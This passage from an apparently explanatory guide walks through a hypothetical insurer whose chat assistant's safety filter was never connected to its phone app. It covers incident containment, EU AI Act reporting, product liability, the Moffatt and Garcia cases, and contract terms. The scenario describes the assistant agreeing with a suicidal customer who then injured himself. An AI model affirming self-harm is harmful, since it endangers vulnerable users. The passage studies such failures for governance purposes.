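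Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation. OpenAI promised to review how it sets expectations for isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

A critic quoted by The Record objected that Irregular's account gave no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria by which outsiders could verify them. The account also doesn't quite match Anthropic's. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", but customers need a precise answer to know which of their tests were affected. SC Media's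 *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers ask whether the tester could identify, months later, every run that used a faulty configuration. To do that, the tester would need to record, for each run, the software version, the configuration and the person who approved the run.

The insurer could repeat the laboratories' mistake with its own copy of the chat. Novak might believe that the copy contains only invented claims files when it is still connected to the real claims system. Switching off its filter would then expose real customers. Before Novak switches it off, Haddad should ask the copy for a real customer's file and confirm that the copy can't open it.

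## Reporting, repair and liability when a tool fails

Suppose Haddad runs his first acceptance test only after the insurer's assistant has been in use for 60 days. The filter blocks the test messages he sends from the website but never receives those he sends from the phone app, because the contractor connected the app to an endpoint without the filter. In the same week, a woman calls about her brother, Mr Keller, who is in hospital after injuring himself. Before the injury, he had told the assistant in the app that he saw no reason to go on, and the assistant had agreed with him.

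About 20 messages a day in the app get a harmful reply, or about 1,200 since launch. A connected filter would have caught about 1,080 of them.

### The first week

Novak can stop further harm without understanding the fault by closing the chat in the app and sending customers to the website, where the filter works. The people who write the app's other 19,980 daily messages would have the minor nuisance of opening another page. Osei can put a crisis line number in the app, because other customers may have received replies like Keller's and nobody knows who they are.

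Before Novak connects the filter, he should save the current settings, the cloud company's usage figures and a copy of the app, because the repair may overwrite evidence of what went wrong. The insurer's log never covered the app either, so the conversation may survive only on Keller's phone and with the company that developed the model. If that company keeps conversations for 30 days and Keller wrote his message 27 days ago, the insurer has three days to ask it not to delete its copy. Under zero data retention, the company would have no copy.

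The insurer should tell the cloud company and the contractor on the same day. It can give them the endpoint, the times and Haddad's test messages without sending any customer conversations. The cloud company may know whether its other customers have the same problem.

Repairing a phone app takes longer than repairing a website, because customers have to install the new version. If a tenth of the app's traffic still comes from the old version a week later, 2,000 messages a day will bypass the filter. The cloud company or Novak therefore has to block the old endpoint before the chat reopens, and Haddad has to repeat his test.

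Finally, the insurer should look for the same gap elsewhere. Haddad would start with the log and the monitor, which don't cover the app for the same reason, and then check everything else the contractor built.

| Step | Help the insurer needs | What the contract should already promise |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | The cloud company blocks the old endpoint | A contact who can do this at any hour |
| Preserve records | The model's developer and the contractor keep their copies | A stop to deletion within a day of a request, and access to the insurer's own data |
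| Tell the suppliers | They establish whether the fault lies in the tool or the connection | A deadline for the answer |
| Tell the authority | They explain how the system works and what changed | Help with official reports, even after the contract ends |
| Repair | The contractor changes the app, and the cloud company confirms that the filter receives its traffic | Urgent work at an agreed price, and permission to test with forbidden messages |
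| Look elsewhere | They list every connection they built | Warnings about similar faults at other customers |

An insurer that starts negotiating these promises during the incident will probably get them too late to save Keller's conversation.

### Reporting to the provider and the authority

Even though a man is in hospital, the AI Act does not require an incident report about the chat, because the chat is not a high-risk system. If the app also disclosed personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation usually gives the insurer 72 hours to notify the data protection authority.

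Suppose that in 2028 the insurer discovers that nobody ever connected the monitor that compares the pricing system's premiums between groups, and that the system has been charging women more for the same cover, which EU law forbids. The AI Act's definition of a *serious incident* includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

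According to the AI Act Service Desk, Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The exception for financial institutions does not mention incident reports, so the insurer probably still has to report serious incidents.

The vendor must then make its own report, for which the European Commission's *Article 73* sets three time limits. The vendor must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The last of these could apply if the vendor sold the same pricing system in several countries. The vendor may submit an incomplete first report.

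These periods run from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the insurer's awareness starts the period, an insurer that investigates alone for 12 days leaves the vendor three days to report. The phrase may apply only when the deployer reports the incident itself, but the insurer can avoid the question by calling the vendor on the first day.

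If the insurer can't reach the vendor, Article 73 applies to the insurer. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, confirms that the deployer must then report the incident, though the Act does not specify how long the deployer must keep trying to reach the vendor first. Reports go to the country where the incident occurred. If nobody knows the exact place, the deployer's business location counts instead under draft guidance that the European Commission published for consultation in 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

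After reporting, the vendor must investigate and correct the system. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A vendor that fixes the problem by connecting the monitor and overwriting the old configuration before telling them could therefore break the law.

It is unclear when these duties begin. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists a start date of 2 August 2026, but the insurer's duties under Article 26 don't begin until December 2027. Taken literally, these dates mean the vendor might have to report incidents before the Act requires the insurer to tell the vendor about them. The vendor could argue that a reporting duty for high-risk systems makes no sense before the other rules for those systems apply.

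### Warnings from providers to deployers

Deployers also need warnings from providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported it. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses such as pricing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*.

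The article leaves out most of the suppliers in the insurer's case. It doesn't apply to the chat, and for the pricing system the duty falls on the vendor, not on the cloud company whose filter or log the vendor built in. The duty also depends on a breach of the Act. If a filter catches fewer harmful messages after an update, its supplier can reasonably doubt that this is a breach.

No general rule in the AI Act requires the supplier of a filter, monitor or log to tell every deployer that the tool has stopped working or never worked. Other laws fill part of this gap. A company that processes personal data for the insurer must tell it about a breach of that data, but a filter can skip messages without leaking any data. Suppliers don't always report such failures voluntarily. Microsoft, for example, decided not to tell customers about the missing entries in Copilot's audit log.

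The insurer therefore needs a clause in its contracts requiring the supplier to warn it of faults, including those already repaired, because it may still be relying on records from the faulty period. Each warning should state when the fault began and which traffic it affected. Haddad could not tell from a notice saying only "We have resolved an issue with content filtering" whether to search one day of conversations or a year of them.

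### The revised Product Liability Directive

Keller may also want compensation. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring them under the new ones.

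EU countries have to adopt the directive into their own law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers, found that only three of the 27 countries had done so in September. Ireland's government said it would meet the 9 December deadline but had published no draft law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

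The new rules treat software as a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet. The insurer had the chat built and put its own name on it, so it probably counts as the chat's manufacturer. It could be liable for Keller's injury even if it was not at fault, although it thinks of itself as a customer of AI companies. The insurer might answer that the harmful reply was information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Keller would argue that software produced the reply and that the software lacked a protection people could expect. Courts have not yet settled this question.

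The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover lost money, privacy violations or discrimination on their own. A woman who was charged too high a premium would need another legal basis for her claim, and so would a customer whose savings were stolen by a thief who had read a claims file.

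The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the product. A court must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. The preamble in the European Union's official text gives a smoke alarm as an example, and a filter fits the description well. But Keller's message never reached the filter, so its supplier can use a defence available to component makers and argue that the filter worked and the defect lay in the design of the chat.

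The result depends on which step went wrong. In each row below, the chat is assumed to be defective and to have caused the injury.

| What went wrong | Insurer, as manufacturer of the chat | Supplier of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor never connected the app | Probably liable | Probably not, if the instructions were clear |
| The instructions wrongly said that the filter covered every endpoint | Probably liable | Probably liable |
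| The supplier's update made a hosted filter skip the app | Probably liable | Probably liable, although the defect came after the sale |
| The insurer did not install an update to a downloaded filter | Probably liable | Probably not |
| The insurer never switched on a filter that arrives off | Probably liable | Unclear |

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control. This matters for hosted filters because their suppliers can change them at any time.

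The outcome in the last row is the hardest to predict. The supplier will cite the manual's instruction to switch the filter on. Keller could reply that some customers predictably never open the settings page, and that under the preamble a warning can't make a defective product safe. A court may find that a clearly optional part was missing from the finished product, which would leave only the insurer liable.

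If both companies are liable, Keller can recover the whole sum from either. The supplier of a defective filter can't reduce what it owes him by showing that the insurer also failed to test the filter. No contract can limit his rights. A free filter developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, so an insurer that builds one into its chat can't share the liability with its developers.

Once Keller has made his claim plausible, the court can order the insurer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the insurer refuses, the court must presume that the chat was defective unless the insurer proves otherwise. The same presumption applies when a product lacks the logging capability the law requires. This second rule could matter in other cases involving the pricing system, but the Act requires no log for the chat.

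The missing app log will still put the insurer at a disadvantage, because Keller may have the conversation on his phone and the insurer has no record to dispute it with. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Keller shows that it is likely. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", which might lower the threshold further.

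Keller has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the insurer deletes its records after six months, they will be gone for at least the last two and a half years of that period. Lind should therefore exempt records of a known incident from the usual deletion schedule.

### Claims that still require fault

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to bring. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed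 the gaps left by the withdrawal with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei. Kokalari is right that the AI Act contains many duties, but a fine for breaching one doesn't compensate the woman who paid too much for her health insurance. Her claim depends mostly on national law.

Italy has adopted some of the missing rules. Under Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, a court can order a company to disclose logs and details of human oversight even if the company isn't a party to the case, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. A court could therefore order the integrator to disclose the pricing system's logs, which only the integrator holds. When someone claims damage from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage unless the company shows otherwise.

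The decree also made it a crime for a professional deployer to intentionally fail to carry out the legally required human oversight of a high-risk system, if this endangers life or safety. The crime wouldn't cover an insurer that merely forgot to connect the filter on its chat.

In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so British law has not yet changed.

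### Moffatt and Garcia

Courts have decided little about AI safety tools so far. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot suggested he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking, but Air Canada's staff later told him this was not allowed.

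Law360 reports that Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The airline also tried to rely on its contract, but that defence failed because it did not give the tribunal the relevant terms.

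*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is good evidence that a company can't blame its chatbot as though the chatbot were somebody else, but the decision doesn't bind other courts. In an email discussion of the case (Daly, 2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The tribunal had no reason to consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the loss. The chatbot's reply was wrong but polite, so an ordinary harm filter would have let it through.

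In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a character in the Character.AI app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the court dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

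Google had to defend itself as the alleged maker of a component of Character.AI's app. Winston & Strawn, a law firm, explains that Garcia alleged Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied infrastructure essential to running it. On those allegations, the court held that Google could be liable because it had "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google denied that it had created, designed or managed the app or any part of it. The two companies were also unusually close. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Character.AI's technology began inside Google, which later licensed it and hired key engineers. An ordinary cloud company that rents out a filter would have a better defence than Google.

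At that stage of an American case, the court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death.

Neither case decided who is liable when a provider supplies a safety tool and the deployer never finishes installing it. A lawyer for Keller could use *Moffatt* to argue that the insurer must take care over its chatbot's replies, and *Garcia* to argue that a supplier closely involved in building a chat can be a defendant. A supplier worried about *Garcia* might avoid helping with the connection, in case a court treats the help as substantial participation.

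### What standard terms do with the loss

The insurer and its suppliers usually agree in advance how to divide such losses. According to TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, providers often try to shift responsibility for harmful output to their customers, though customers can sometimes negotiate.

Disclaimers limit or exclude the provider's liability. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Product Liability Directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

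A disclaimer puts the loss on the party best able to prevent it for some faults but not others. Haddad could have found the unfiltered app in an hour, while the cloud company didn't know the insurer wanted a filter there. Leaving that loss with the insurer gives it a good reason to test.

A liability cap can leave the cloud company with little contractual reason to prevent hidden faults on its side. Suppose such a fault has a 1% chance each year of costing the insurer €500,000, an expected loss of €5,000, and the cloud company could prevent it by inspecting the insurer's setup for €3,000 a year. The inspection would save the two companies money overall. But if the contract caps the cloud company's liability at €100,000, the inspection saves it only €1,000 a year in expected payments. The cap would have to exceed €300,000 for the inspection to save the cloud company more than it costs. The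 company might still inspect the setup to keep its customers.

**Usage duties** require the customer to follow the provider's policies. They can help prevent harm if they name a specific step, such as sending every upload through the filter. TechTarget notes that providers can usually change policies on their own, unlike contracts. The insurer could therefore miss a new duty if nobody there rereads the policies. Rules against bypassing safeguards could also prohibit Haddad's tests, so the insurer needs written permission for them.

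**Indemnities** require one company to cover another's losses from certain claims. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?*, Tim Sanders, of the software marketplace G2, says that vendors may seek indemnification and that customers should negotiate it. If Keller sues the cloud company and wins, the company can't use its terms against him, but an indemnity might let it recover the money from the insurer. Unless national law restricts this, a broad indemnity could make the insurer pay even for a faulty update it could not have detected.

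The provider can suspend a customer, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. Suspension can stop further harm within minutes, but it doesn't compensate anyone for harm already done. It can also lock the insurer out of records it needs to investigate, so the contract should guarantee read access to logs and settings during a suspension.

Under a fairer contract, the insurer would bear losses from the steps it agreed to perform, and the supplier would bear losses from faults in its own tool. The contract would also remove the cap on liability for any fault the supplier knew about and did not disclose, since the insurer can't test for every fault and the supplier can easily warn it about known ones. A small insurer may not be able to get these terms. Sanders suggests that companies ask their lawyers about insurance against data leaks, which could pay for part of the loss but might not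 cover an injury like Keller's.
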